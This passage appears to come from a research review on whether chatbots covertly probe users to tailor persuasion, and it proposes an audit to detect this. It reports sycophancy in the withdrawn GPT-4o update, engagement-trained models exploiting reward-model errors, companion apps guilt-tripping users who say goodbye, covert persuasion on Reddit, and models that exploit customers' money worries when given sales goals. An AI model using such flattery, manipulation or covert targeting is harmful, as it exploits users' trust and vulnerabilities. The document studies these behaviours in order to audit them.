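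Predicting who will be persuaded helps a persuader only if it changes what the persuader does. The clearest example is a person's starting opinion, which affected the AI's advantage over human persuaders more than any other characteristic did, and which a chatbot can learn by asking. But when Hackenburg and colleagues gave their chatbots each person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, persuasion increased by less than half a point, presumably because the best arguments were much the same regardless of that information.

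Knowing who is persuadable would matter more if failed attempts had a downside for the chatbot. In a survey experiment they have none, since the participant has agreed to the conversation and the researchers measure only the average shift in opinion. A commercial chatbot that annoys people may lose them, so it would benefit from pressing only those who are likely to give way, as the flattering chatbot did in the toy model. Survey experiments can't measure that benefit.

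### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closer to these commercial conditions. The researchers built their own chatbot service, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, with web search, voice and a daily news digest. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group of 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. Another 632 kept it but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study. The remaining 1,422 got a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.

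The covert chatbot was instructed to watch for conversations that already touched on subjects such as jobs, money, taxes or automation. At most once per conversation, it was to mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it. If no natural opening came up, it was not to bring it up. Another language model checked the results and removed closing paragraphs in which the remark seemed forced.

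The researchers had expected the chatbot to raise basic income with nearly everyone in the group it was supposed to persuade. They paid all participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and had chosen basic income partly because so many everyday topics lead to it. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economic news story to the digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, the share had risen to 60%, but the chatbot had brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

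| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for payments of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade", in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

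The covert effect was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 0.069. The single open conversation had an effect about ten times as large.

Rare exposure explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the argument against their own view by 51 percentage points. If only people who heard it could be affected, the average effect on them was about

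$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.067$$

standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard more than twice as many covert arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, 1.87 compared with 0.78 on average, and were no more persuaded. A couple of sentences in a conversation about something else are evidently a weak form of persuasion. They may also wear off quickly. Among people who had a conversation with a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert group's shift was 0.099, though the researchers looked at this only afterwards and people's own behavior determined who was in that subgroup.

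The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. They didn't use it less during the study, however. Everyone had agreed to take part in research that might expose them to persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary customers.

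Predicting who would be persuaded was no easier here than in the survey experiments. Velez and colleagues compared 17 subgroups and mostly found no statistically distinguishable differences. People who had trusted the chatbot before the covert phase moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This trial meets the condition of covertness better than almost any other, but it didn't test probing. The chatbot was told to argue, but not to find out which arguments worked on whom. Its instructions didn't forbid it to learn about its users, though, and it started with some knowledge of them. The researchers had asked people who already used another AI to bring a "handoff document" from that AI listing their preferences and instructions, which the service added to the chatbot's prompt. People in all three groups could do this, so comparing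 the groups can't show how much the documents added to persuasion.

If the chatbot had tried to work out which arguments moved each person, it would have had very little data, because it argued its assigned side an average of only 1.2 times per person in eight weeks. Kaptein and van Halteren's email system had difficulty learning even from nine reminders. A chatbot running covert experiments for a single political goal would have few chances to test its arguments, because the subject would rarely come up. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says the difficulty is getting someone's attention.

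That limit applies only to persuading people about something they didn't come to discuss. A chatbot trained to win approval can seek it in every conversation, because any reply can please or annoy the user. A shop's chatbot can try to persuade customers whenever they ask what to buy. The woman with the phone plan, for example, raises the subject herself and later returns to ask about insurance. If a chatbot learns to probe its users, it is more likely to do so in settings like these than in a covert political campaign, and the field experiment provides little evidence about these settings.

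### The missing trial

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers gave the chatbot either a ready-made profile of the person or no profile. The profiles contained survey answers, demographics or sensor readings. A profile that the chatbot built by probing the user would be closer to the persuasion profiles in Kaptein and van Halteren's email system. It could add much more than 0.43 points, because it would be based on direct measurements of persuadability rather than guesses from age or party. It could also add less, because those measurements would come from a handful of ambiguous replies.

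*Tailored to you* (2026) comes closest to testing a profile built from conversation. For five days, 992 people asked language models for advice. Some models had no information about the person, some had answers to a survey taken before the study, and some drew on the person's earlier conversations. Personalization changed people's attitudes and how they sought advice and shared information. If a chatbot affects how much people tell it, it also affects how much it can learn about them, which matters for probing. But the study was designed to examine how people relate to personalized AI, not to measure how much more persuasive a model becomes when it remembers someone. The memory held what users happened to say while asking for advice, so it was closer to passive inference than to probing.

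A trial of probing would have to run for weeks, with a chatbot that remembers its users and chooses some of its questions to find out what sways them. Probing may help more over weeks than in one conversation, because persuasion can fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If persuasion fades, the chatbot has to repeat it, and each time it could use what it had learned about the user and learn more.

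Such a trial would need many conversations unless the benefit of probing were large. Judging by the precision that Hackenburg and colleagues achieved with about 91,000 conversations, a trial would need over 40,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. For the same chance of detecting a gain of 3 points, which is similar to the advantage of a conversation over a written message, it would need only about 900.

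## What is known about chatbots in public use

Velez and colleagues ran their own chatbot service, so they knew its instructions and which version each user had. Outsiders rarely know these things about a commercial chatbot. The public record consists of company papers and blog posts, an audit of companion apps, privacy policies, and a secret experiment on a web forum, revealed in 2025. None of it documents a chatbot that met all four conditions for a covert adaptive experiment on its user, and in every case evidence of probing is missing.

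| Case | Infers a trait | Probes | Tailors to it | Covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No evidence | No evidence | Possibly, through memory | Unannounced |
| Chai and Meta chatbots trained for engagement | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Not reported |
| Companion apps' replies to goodbyes | No evidence | Not tested | Not tested | Partly |
| Reddit experiment | Yes, from old posts | No | Yes, in one group of three | Yes |
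| Personalized ads in ChatGPT | Interests, at least | Unknown | Yes, in the choice of ad | Disclosed in general terms |

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed delusional statements. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

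The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably increased the flattery further because it can favor agreeable replies. Williams and Carroll had seen a similar effect with simulated thumbs-up. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't include a comparison with a model trained on everything except the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the buttons.

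Training on approval probably taught the model to flatter almost everyone, which requires no knowledge of the individual. The one hint of tailoring is OpenAI's remark that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. A chatbot that has stored a user's opinions can agree with those opinions before the user raises them. That would be passive inference about what the user believes rather than how easily they are persuaded.

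Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a split test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports second-hand that this version had won the split tests because users came back more often. If so, OpenAI was also selecting for a longer-term effect than the thumbs data measured, much like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

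A company with access to every conversation released a model whose flattery was obvious to users within days. A model that asked slightly too many personal questions would be much harder to notice.

In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should discourage flattery that people tire of. In the toy model of flattery, however, a probe increases the chatbot's total reward when rewards count over a longer period and the chatbot remembers the answer. The same change could therefore strengthen the incentive to probe, depending on how OpenAI measures satisfaction.

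### Companion chatbots trained for engagement

Chai's experiments of 2023 show how much a company can gain by selecting replies for engagement. Irvine and colleagues compared their chatbot with and without the reward model that chose its replies. In their best tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. A separate 30-day test with new users compared three things that the reward model could predict:

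| The reward model favored replies after which the user would | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The replies that kept people talking longest were not the most likely to bring them back, so rewarding a chatbot for "engagement" can encourage quite different behavior depending on whether the company measures conversation length or return visits.

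The experiments also provide weak evidence about profiling. The reward model read only the most recent part of the conversation. Extending this part from 128 to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) made conversations 2.65% longer, but doubling it again made no difference. The second increase should have helped if users' earlier reactions were valuable for choosing the next reply. But the reward model was tiny by today's standards and may have been unable to use the extra text.

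Chai's later *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) compared chat models in split tests by user retention and the average time each visitor spent. Meta then applied engagement training to the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* reports week-long split tests of eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025, usually with a tenth of the traffic on each side. Seven versions increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much users engaged with them. The exception was version 12, whose users engaged 2.9% less even though the reward model had rated it very highly. The developers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model.

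Meta trained these characters by taking part of a stored conversation and optimizing only the next reply. Training therefore didn't directly reward a question for what the chatbot later did with the answer. But one signal Meta used to select training examples was the predicted chance that the user would write back within ten minutes, and a question can score well on that just because the user is likely to answer it. Training like this could produce a chatbot that asks many questions without learning anything from the answers.

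Meta has also tested engagement signals on its general assistant. In the split test of models trained on heart emojis, Han and colleagues found that the most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline. They chose hearts partly because giving more of them on the first day correlated with being active in the second week.

A newer Meta system screens models before any user sees them. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier to predict from a reply whether the user would return for a new session within six hours. To compare two versions of an assistant, they have each answer 4,832 stored messages, score the answers, and convert the difference in scores into a predicted change in engagement. They checked the method against 27 live experiments. In eight that ran after they finalized the method, it never predicted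 a significant change in the wrong direction, while the classifier's raw score did so in 31 of 113 comparisons.

Li and colleagues use the predictions to choose among training checkpoints and to adjust the assistant's standing instructions, but randomized tests still decide what Meta launches. They don't use the classifier as a training reward. Still, a company that can easily screen many versions of an assistant for their ability to bring people back selects more strongly for that ability than a company that can test only a few. The main form of the test scores a single reply, so an assistant that made good use of a user's answers would gain nothing from doing so unless the classifier already scored its first reply highly.

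In all of this work, the company or the training process runs the experiments. The companies learned which replies engage people on average. None of these papers examines whether any of the resulting chatbots also learned which replies engage a particular person.

### Apps that don't want users to leave

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which can tell the company that they are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11.5% of conversations on the wellness app Flourish and 23.2% on the older Cleverbot. They then tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and then said goodbye. Two coders judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the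 user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the tactics are part of the apps' default behavior, since they appeared after only a short chat, and that they reflect whether a company designs for retention or for well-being. The second claim is less certain. Chai has published more than most about training for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. A model could also pick up clingy lines from romantic fiction or from its character description, and an audit of replies can't show where they came from.

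The tactics keep people talking. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, each participant chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies copied from the audit. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after the polite farewell and 3.60 after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Guilt was much less effective, and people sent an average of 0.93 messages after the chatbot claimed to exist solely for them. Many people who stayed were curious, some were angry, and others were being polite. In a sample of those who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

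These replies meet at most part of one condition. The user gives the cue voluntarily, and it reveals a passing intention rather than a lasting trait. The app may not disclose that the replies are meant to keep the user from leaving, but a plea not to go makes that aim fairly obvious. In a further experiment, such tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated and to want to quit the app.

People reacted so differently that an app could gain from learning which hook works on whom. The audit couldn't have detected such learning, because the researchers used a fresh account or conversation each time and stopped at the first reply to the goodbye. They could test for it by making some simulated users give in to guilt and others only to curiosity, then sending them all back the next day to say goodbye again.

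### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there. They describe the method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

1. A model filtered out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023.
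2. The system assigned each remaining post at random to one of three groups. In the generic group, the models saw only the post. In the personalized group, they also had information about its author. In the third, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote in the forum's own style.
3. For the personalized group, another model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
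4. The models drafted 16 replies, and a further model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
5. A semi-automated account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes.

A researcher reviewed the comments to keep anything harmful or unethical from being posted. The team commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those later deleted, leaving 478. Personalized comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, those in the forum's style 9%, and ordinary users' direct replies 3%. The 3% includes people who may have put little effort into a comment, but the personalized comments also did better than 98% of the forum's most successful regulars. The researchers report that no user said they suspected an AI had written the comments.

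Using the author's inferred traits added about one percentage point. If the groups were of similar size, that difference has a standard error of about four points, so the experiment provides no evidence that the traits helped. The result is consistent with the small benefit from personal information that Hackenburg and colleagues found in their much larger trials.

The experiment meets three of the four conditions. A model inferred lasting traits, the system used them to tailor an argument, and the people concerned didn't know that they were arguing with a machine or that it had a profile of them. The experiment doesn't meet the fourth condition, probing, because the profile came from what people had already written, and the procedure ended when the comment was posted, with no step that used the author's reply to choose another message. The traits were also demographic, so they reveal little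 about which appeals work on a person. Most importantly, the researchers chose the goal, the traits and the secrecy. The experiment shows what people can make language models do to strangers, but it is no evidence that a chatbot would choose to do it.

The researchers disclosed the study to the forum's moderators, who told members about it in late April 2025. Reddit called the study "improper and highly unethical", as Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the moderators objected that the team had moved towards personalization without a new ethics review, and pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same kind of persuasion with a simulated version of the forum. A formal complaint followed, with calls for an apology and for the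 results to stay unpublished.

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university stood by its approval and gave the principal investigator a warning, as Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The team then scrapped the study. The figures above come from an abstract the team wrote while the experiment was still running, and other researchers can't check them against a full paper.

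### What OpenAI tells its users, and what the law requires

ChatGPT now has several of the parts that a persuasion profile would need. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lets users decide whether ChatGPT remembers details from one chat to the next, whether their chats help train its models, and what data it uses to personalize ads. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company may also train on what people share if they give feedback, such as by clicking a thumbs-up button.

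OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*. The ads go to people on the free and Go plans. In Europe, OpenAI needs a user's consent to personalize them. With consent, it can use past chats, the ads the person has viewed or hidden, and information from advertisers, which could include purchases. Without consent, it chooses ads based on the current chat, the device, the time and the location. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads don't change the chatbot's answers.

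An ad system with user accounts, many ads and purchase data could meet all three of Kaptein and van Halteren's requirements for building persuasion profiles. In its policies, OpenAI doesn't describe such a profile or disclose whether the system ever shows an ad partly to learn from the user's reaction, as a bandit algorithm would.

The US policy includes a promise not to process "sensitive data" to infer characteristics about the user. In American privacy law, that term covers information such as health and ethnic origin. The promise would probably not cover an estimate of how readily the phone customer follows the majority, based on her remarks about data plans.

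These documents barely mention split tests, in which different users get different versions of a model. The European policy lists analysing how people use the service, improving it and doing research, but does not list split tests separately, so a user who read it closely would still not know whether they were in one. However, OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode describes these tests as a normal step before an update.

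The most directly relevant law is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the rules on fines, which can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, since August 2025. The ban applies only where there is significant harm, so secretly testing a user does not by itself break it, but a companion app that learned how to keep a vulnerable teenager from logging off might. EU data-protection law covers more of the process, because it treats automated predictions about a person's preferences or behavior as profiling even when no harm follows. It also gives people a right to object to profiling for direct marketing.

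### Why so little is public

Conversation logs would show whether a chatbot's later advice depends on how the user answered an earlier question, and the reward's definition would show whether training can credit that question for a later success. Outsiders also need to know which users were in which split test. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a change in a chatbot's manner is an update, a test or an adaptation to the user. The companies hold all three kinds of record and have good reasons to withhold much of this information, starting with their users' privacy. They also omit details from what they publish. For example, Han and colleagues removed the numbers from their graph comparing predicted and actual hearts. *CharacterFlywheel*, a company paper, calls the development of conversational AI "largely opaque".

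The lack of a documented case is stronger evidence if a case would have been easy to find. De Freitas and colleagues could spot a manipulative goodbye from a single reply, so finding none in 200 replies from Flourish is good evidence that such goodbyes are rare there. But a probe for persuadability may look like any other question, and only a comparison across many conversations would expose it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a widely used chatbot probes its users this way, and a 5% chance that outsiders would have documented it by now if it did. The lack of a documented case should lower their 20% estimate only to about 19%. The companies' secrecy shouldn't raise it much either, since they would keep the same records private if their chatbots weren't probing users.

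## Detecting probing from conversations

Someone who suspects a chatbot of probing its users will probably start by searching transcripts for questions that depend on earlier answers. These questions don't prove probing, because any good assistant asks them. A sensible adviser asks the phone customer about her commute if she says she is on wifi most of the day, but asks something else if she says she streams films on the train. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes assistants that now ask clarifying questions before recommending anything, because people's first requests often leave out what the assistant needs to know.

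Advice that changes with a user's earlier answer is also weak evidence of probing, because ordinary assistants respond strongly to small changes in what a user says. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) took real conversations in which people had asked an AI coach for help with a board game. They rewrote one of the player's messages and regenerated the coach's next reply. Changing "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would be a good move now?" raised the share of replies that gave the best move from 46% to 94%. The share rose in all four models they tried, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

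An audit therefore has to find differences that the task can't explain, which it could do in five steps. Researchers already use matched users, replays, and comparisons with and without a sales goal, though for other purposes. Scoring each question for what it reveals about the user's susceptibility, and tracing how the answer affects later pressure on the user, is derived from the theory of adaptive testing. Nobody appears to have published an audit that combines these methods to look for probing.

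### Step one: matched customers

The auditor creates pairs of simulated customers who want the same thing and differ only in a planted cue. In the phone shop, both customers are on wifi all day, lean towards the cheaper plan and later ask about insurance. One has an extra instruction to go along with what other people choose. The same plan suits both, so if the chatbot consistently treats them differently, their needs can't be the reason.

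This is the best-established part of the design. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) gives models identical requests that differ only in the user's stated age, gender or nationality. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) tests online platforms with personas that differ in one visible attribute. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), which studies replies to people in distress, tests disclosures such as "I'm Muslim" or "I'm disabled" and uses "I'm a student" and "I'm a teacher" as controls, to measure the effect of disclosing anything at all. As a similar control, a phone-shop audit could include a customer who mentions that she is left-handed.

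In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test of susceptibility. They wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, and customer messages that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now." They collected 619,600 replies from 15 models.

In all these designs, the user discloses the cue at the start, so the chatbot has nothing to find out. To test for probing, an auditor also needs pairs of users who open identically and reveal their difference only in their answers, as in the last variant of Williams and Carroll's therapy setting. A chatbot that probes should ask revealing questions mainly when the opening hides the trait. If it asks them just as often after a customer has said that she always buys whatever is popular, the questions are probably routine.

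### Step two: replay with one answer changed

Two matched customers may be discussing different things after a few turns, because one who says "perhaps I should do the same" moves the chat towards the unlimited plan. The auditor can avoid this by replaying a finished conversation, changing only the customer's answer about what other people choose and keeping the rest, including her later question about insurance. The chatbot then answers that question again in both the original and the changed version.

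Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used replays in an audit of nine chatbots, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They ran 810 conversations with simulated users who had vulnerabilities such as depression or mania, and another model rated how concerning each reply was from 1 to 10. When a reply first scored 7 or more, they rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer and generated the reply again. The new reply was much less concerning than one generated after the original message. When they instead replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one and continued the conversation, its later replies stayed slightly less concerning for the five turns they measured.

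Generating a new reply after the unchanged message was essential, because a second try at an unusually bad reply will often be milder, whatever the user wrote. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), which replays games between AI agents, also runs unedited copies, because its model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. The auditor has to know how much replies vary by chance before attributing any difference to the customer's answer.

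A chatbot that has already written "most people choose unlimited" may write the line about insurance simply because that earlier remark is in the transcript. The method in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) could test this. It replaces one of the model's earlier messages with a neutral placeholder, keeps the user's recorded messages, and has the model write its later replies again. If removing the earlier remark makes the line about insurance disappear, but changing the customer's answer does not, the chatbot was copying its earlier remark.

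Even a clean difference between replays shows only that the chatbot adapted, which it could do without probing the user. A polite shop assistant, for example, will stop telling a customer what other people buy if she says she doesn't care.

### Step three: score what each question could reveal

The auditor next calculates the expected information gain of each of the chatbot's questions twice, once for the task (which plan is right for the customer) and once for the trait (how much the customer defers to the majority). The auditor can estimate the probability of each reply by putting the question to many simulated customers with known needs and traits. Half of them should need a lot of data and half only a little, with equal numbers of deferential and independent people in each half. Otherwise, data needs and deference could be correlated in the sample, and a question about data would then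 seem to reveal deference.

The table gives an example with invented answer rates.

| Question | Information about the right plan | Information about deference |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you use more than 10 gigabytes last month?" | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| "Most people choose unlimited. Does that fit how you use your phone?" | 0.16 bits | 0.05 bits |
| "Do you like to know what other customers chose?" | 0 | 0.12 bits |

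(The rates behind the middle row are that 90% of deferential heavy users say yes, 80% of independent heavy users, 60% of deferential light users and 20% of independent light users.)

A question like the last one doesn't help choose a plan, so an auditor would flag it. But a chatbot that had learned to probe might well ask questions like the middle one instead, because they also help with the task. To catch that, the auditor has to compare questions that are equally useful for choosing a plan and see whether the chatbot tends to pick the ones that reveal more about deference.

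Two papers offer ways to measure what an assistant needs to know about the user for a task. *The Severance Problem* (2026) scores an assistant by the share of decision-changing facts about the user that it asks about. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) searches for the least personal information a model needs to give an equally useful answer. It also found weaknesses in using language models to judge this kind of trade-off between privacy and usefulness. That is a reason to estimate a question's value from simulated answers instead of asking a model whether the question looks relevant.

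### Step four: follow the answer into the later advice

The auditor then checks whether the chatbot advises deferential and independent customers differently about insurance, both in which appeal it uses and in how hard it presses.

Jiang and colleagues' method suits this, although they applied it to single replies. They asked each model for its recommendation 20 times without giving it a goal and kept only the decisions where it clearly preferred one option. They then told the model to sell the other. In one case, an airline customer short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times, but once told to promote the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take it.

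Jiang and colleagues counted a reply as exploitative if it used the customer's disclosed situation as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option, decide immediately or stop consulting others. Their measure of targeting is

$$(e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

where each $e$ is a rate of exploitative replies. It shows how much more the goal increases exploitation of vulnerable customers than of matched ones. Across the nine open models, it was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 for anxious ones. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject were exploited 3.4 points *less* than those who said they did, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. In total, 12 of the 15 models targeted distress or money worries.

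The same formula would work for a trait the chatbot had to discover. The control would be a copy of the chatbot that receives another customer's answers.

Tactics that change over a conversation are not enough to show that a chatbot is probing its user. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 four-turn scenarios, models tended to confuse the issue early on, use false authority and invented facts in the middle, and encourage dependence towards the end. A fixed script would produce the same sequence, even though it looks like a strategy. Asking the chatbot what it inferred about the user is also unreliable. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) has models label their own claims about a user as stated, inferred, stereotyped or invented, and warns that such self-monitoring misleads.

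### Step five: change the motive

If a chatbot asks revealing questions to persuade customers, it should ask more of them when it has something to sell. The auditor can test this by giving the chatbot the same customers with and without a sales goal. Feedback training could also cause these questions, so the auditor should also compare the model before and after that training.

Published audits show that a goal can change a model's behavior a great deal. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when it was instructed to use such cues. This fell to 8.8% when the model had only a hidden goal and an instruction not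 to deceive. Jiang and colleagues found that an openly stated sales goal raised the share of replies that pushed the chosen option from 13.9% to 54.1% in the open models. When they also told the models to hide the goal, the share fell to 26.2%, but the targeting of people short of money hardly changed.

Models differ widely, however. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies whatever its instructions, and GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers who were short of money less than it exploited their matched controls. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 encouraged more dependence and used more emotional blackmail when instructed to pursue an outcome, while the simulated user's resistance to GPT-5.4 hardly changed. How the user asks also affects the result. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a request of about thirty tokens for a comparison table removed the bias towards sponsored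 products in all twelve models it tested, except when those products were harmful. An auditor should therefore keep the way customers ask the same in every condition.

More manipulative cues did not reliably make Gemini more persuasive, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behavior. A model trained to produce such changes might learn to drop these appeals, so a benchmark that counts them could rate it as less manipulative even as it became more effective. The standard benchmarks Williams and Carroll used did not detect their models' targeted harm.

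Fewer studies have compared a chatbot before and after training. Researchers can do this with open models that they train themselves, as Williams and Carroll did, but only the company has the earlier version of a commercial chatbot. The clearest sign of learned probing would be that feedback training made the chatbot ask more questions that reveal users' traits, that the increase was larger when it could use the answers later, and that its later pitches depended on those answers.

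### How many conversations it takes

Suppose the chatbot uses social pressure in its insurance advice with 20% of independent customers and 25% of deferential ones. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.75\,]}{(0.25 - 0.20)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

conversations. Jiang and colleagues' study was about this size, with up to 1,080 replies per model for each version of a message under each instruction. Weilnhammer and colleagues had only three conversations for each combination of user profile and chatbot, which is enough to find large differences but not one of five points.

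If deferential customers make up 2% of ordinary traffic, an auditor would have to go through about 54,500 conversations to find 1,090 of them. Comparing them with all other customers reduces the number needed to about 600, but finding those still takes about 30,000 conversations. The auditor would also have to recognise deferential customers from what they wrote. With simulated customers, 2,180 conversations are enough, so it makes sense to simulate deferential customers rather than wait for real ones to appear.

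Other parts of the audit need more.

| Comparison | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| Two built profiles, one trait | 1,090 per group |
| The same, with a stricter threshold because the audit tests ten traits | 1,850 per group |
| Two profiles, with and without a sales goal | 2,100 in each of four groups |
| One trait, with a judge that misreads 17% of replies | 3,100 per group |

(The third row assumes that the rate is 20% everywhere except for deferential customers facing a chatbot with a sales goal.)

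Replays can require fewer conversations because each conversation is its own control. If the two versions lead to different results in only 15% of pairs, about 470 pairs are enough to detect a five-point difference. If the chatbot's replies vary so much that the two versions agree no more often than unrelated conversations would, pairing no longer reduces the number needed.

### False alarms and missed cases

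A chatbot can have good reasons to ask about the user rather than the task. *CompAIssionate Other* tests instructions, developed with a clinician, that tell the model to check whether a distressed user is safe. Someone auditing financial advice might flag that check as irrelevant to the investment. A personal question can also affect the user even if the chatbot never uses the answer. *Is That Clear?* found that going through clarifying questions changed how people engaged with the advice that followed, so an auditor has to show that the content of the answer made a difference, and not just the asking.

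Language models that read the transcripts also make errors. Jiang and colleagues trained small models to tell exploitative sales pushes from other sales pushes, and the best was right 83% of the time when it saw both the customer's message and the reply. Large models without this training averaged at most 62%. If a detector for probing were also right 83% of the time, and 1% of conversations contained probing, only about one in 21 of the conversations it flagged would contain probing. A single flagged conversation would therefore not be enough evidence to accuse a chatbot.

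Comparing groups is safer, because errors that are equally common in both groups shrink a difference without creating one. But errors may be more common in one group. On the open models, Jiang and colleagues' detector missed 15% to 29% of exploitative pushes aimed at vulnerable customers and 8% to 16% of those aimed at matched controls. They suspect that sympathetic and exploitative messages share many of the same words. An audit using that detector would understate how much vulnerable customers are targeted relative to the controls.

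The audit can also miss a trait that nobody thought to plant. For example, an auditor who tests for deference could overlook a chatbot that has learned to look for loneliness. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on three of the four vulnerabilities they studied and tested them on the fourth. These detectors ranked exploitative replies above others 73% of the time, compared with 84% for detectors trained on the same number of replies covering all four, and 50% for guessing.

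Before trusting a negative result, the auditor should try the method on a chatbot that is known to probe. Zhan and colleagues told chatbots to collect personal data, and auditing those chatbots would show whether the method can detect questions with a hidden purpose. Those chatbots didn't use the answers to persuade anyone, so the auditor would have to write instructions for a chatbot that asks such questions and uses the answers to persuade.

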